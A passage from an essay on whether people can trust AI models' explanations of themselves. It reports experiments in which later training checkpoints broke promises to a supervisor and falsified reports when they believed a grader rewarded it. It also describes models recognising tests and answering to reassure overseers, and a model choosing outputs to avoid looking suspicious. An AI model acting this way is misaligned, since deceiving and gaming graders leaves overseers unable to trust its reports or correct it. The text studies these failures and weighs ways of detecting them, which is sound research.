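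They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. From these, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task:

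| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 16 | 78 |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A similar pattern appeared when the models could falsify a report. In tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices between what users and leadership wanted changed much less. So they probably had not just become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

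The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training may have had side effects. The experiment also did not test explanations. But a promise to a supervisor is a statement about what the model will do, and the late version often made a promise and broke it when it believed this would be rewarded. If a grader rewarded explanations for sounding helpful, a model with this tendency would have an incentive to give helpful-sounding explanations whether or not they were true.

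Asking such a model whom it would side with may not help. When Højmark and colleagues described the conflict in the prompt instead of in training documents, some models recognised it as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This answer would have reassured an overseer, even though the reasoning behind it was what the overseer was worried about.

### Can people catch a dishonest explainer?

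Because a model might deceive people in conversation, Kim and colleagues suggest checking what it says against its internal state, questioning it until it contradicts itself, and using other methods when the stakes are high.

A model's internal state can reveal things that the model leaves out of what it writes. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an experiment by Zou, Phan and colleagues, who found a pattern in a model's internal state that was correlated with truthfulness. When they strengthened the pattern, the model named Mount Everest as the highest mountain despite instructions to lie. When they weakened it, the model answered an ordinary factual question falsely. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal state showed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model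 wrote nothing about it.

However, researchers need examples they already know to be true or false to find a pattern for truthfulness. In those examples, as in the SmartVault's training, people believe the true statements and disbelieve the false ones, so the pattern might track what people believe rather than what is true. Internal evidence can also be too vague to settle a particular question, as Karvonen and colleagues found with three tools for reading a model's internal state.

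The evidence is stronger when researchers alter the internal state and measure the result, as Kim and colleagues suggest doing during a conversation. If a model's explanation is that a feature had no effect on its answer, but removing the feature changes the answer, researchers don't have to trust either the explanation or their own interpretation of the feature.

Searching for contradictions is less promising. Kim and colleagues argue that keeping up a deception through a long conversation is demanding and gives people many chances to notice inconsistencies. They report no experiment on this, and keeping up a deception should become easier for models as they improve. The human simulator would avoid contradictions easily, because all its answers come from one consistent picture of the world, the questioner's own.

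*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes asking a system follow-up questions about whether an earlier statement was misleading. This could expose a statement that was true but left out something important, as when the robot didn't mention the gap in the wall. But the method assumes that the system answers the follow-up questions truthfully, so it can't establish that a system is honest, though it can make a mostly honest one more informative.

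Contradictions between a model's explanations and its behaviour are more useful than contradictions within a conversation. Suppose a bank's model is accompanied by an explanation that it does not use age. The bank can submit the same application with different ages and compare the decisions. This works only if the model behaves the same way during testing as in normal use.

The suggestion to keep conversational explanation for lower-stakes uses is sensible, but the stakes can be hard to know in advance. A conversation that helps a researcher understand a model's taste in short stories is low-stakes unless the researcher later relies on that understanding to decide whether the model is safe to release. Kim and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception. By mid-2026, Højmark and colleagues could cite a case in which a Claude Mythos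 model chose what to submit partly to avoid looking suspicious to anyone who checked. One such case is a reason not to assume cooperation where a false answer could do serious harm, though it doesn't make ordinary conversations with models worthless.

### Uses that need no trust in the explainer

Some uses remain safe because something other than the explainer checks whether a claim is true. A computer-checked proof is valid even if an uncooperative model wrote it. Prover–verifier training aims for similar protection in ordinary language, but the protection is weaker because its verifiers have faced only a limited range of attacks. In both cases, people must still check that the question was the right one.

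People can also use a conversation with the model as a source of ideas to test. The magazine editor, for example, could have the model rank rewritten stories. A dishonest model could waste the editor's time or avoid mentioning the feature that matters most, but it couldn't make a false claim pass a well-designed test. Editors and researchers would need to choose some tests without the model's advice, or they would investigate only what it suggested.

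Researchers could also separate the explainer from the system it explains, as Xuan and colleagues did in their Explanation Navigator. The language model could still describe a chart wrongly, but anyone could check the description against the chart. Such an assistant could help interpretability researchers avoid misreading their tools, even if they didn't trust the model they were studying.

Testing how well overseers predict the system's behaviour is also still useful when the explainer is uncooperative, provided that someone else chooses the cases and scores the predictions against what the system does. If the explainer has misled an overseer about how the system behaves, some of the overseer's predictions should be wrong. The test can't cover behaviour that appears only when nobody is testing, so an overseer with a perfect score could still be wrong about that behaviour.

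Two-way value alignment is harder to make work with an uncooperative explainer. Yuan and colleagues' participants gave better feedback because the scouts truthfully reported why they wanted to take each route. A scout that misreported its reasons could lead its commander to approve the wrong routes. The commander could compare the scout's stated priorities with the routes it took, but that would take longer and might reveal the problem only after a wrong route had caused harm.

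Without trust, people can't rely on a model's account of its own goals, its promises about what it will do when unobserved, or its answers about things that nobody else can check. For example, the SmartVault's owner has to ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there because they have no other way to find out.
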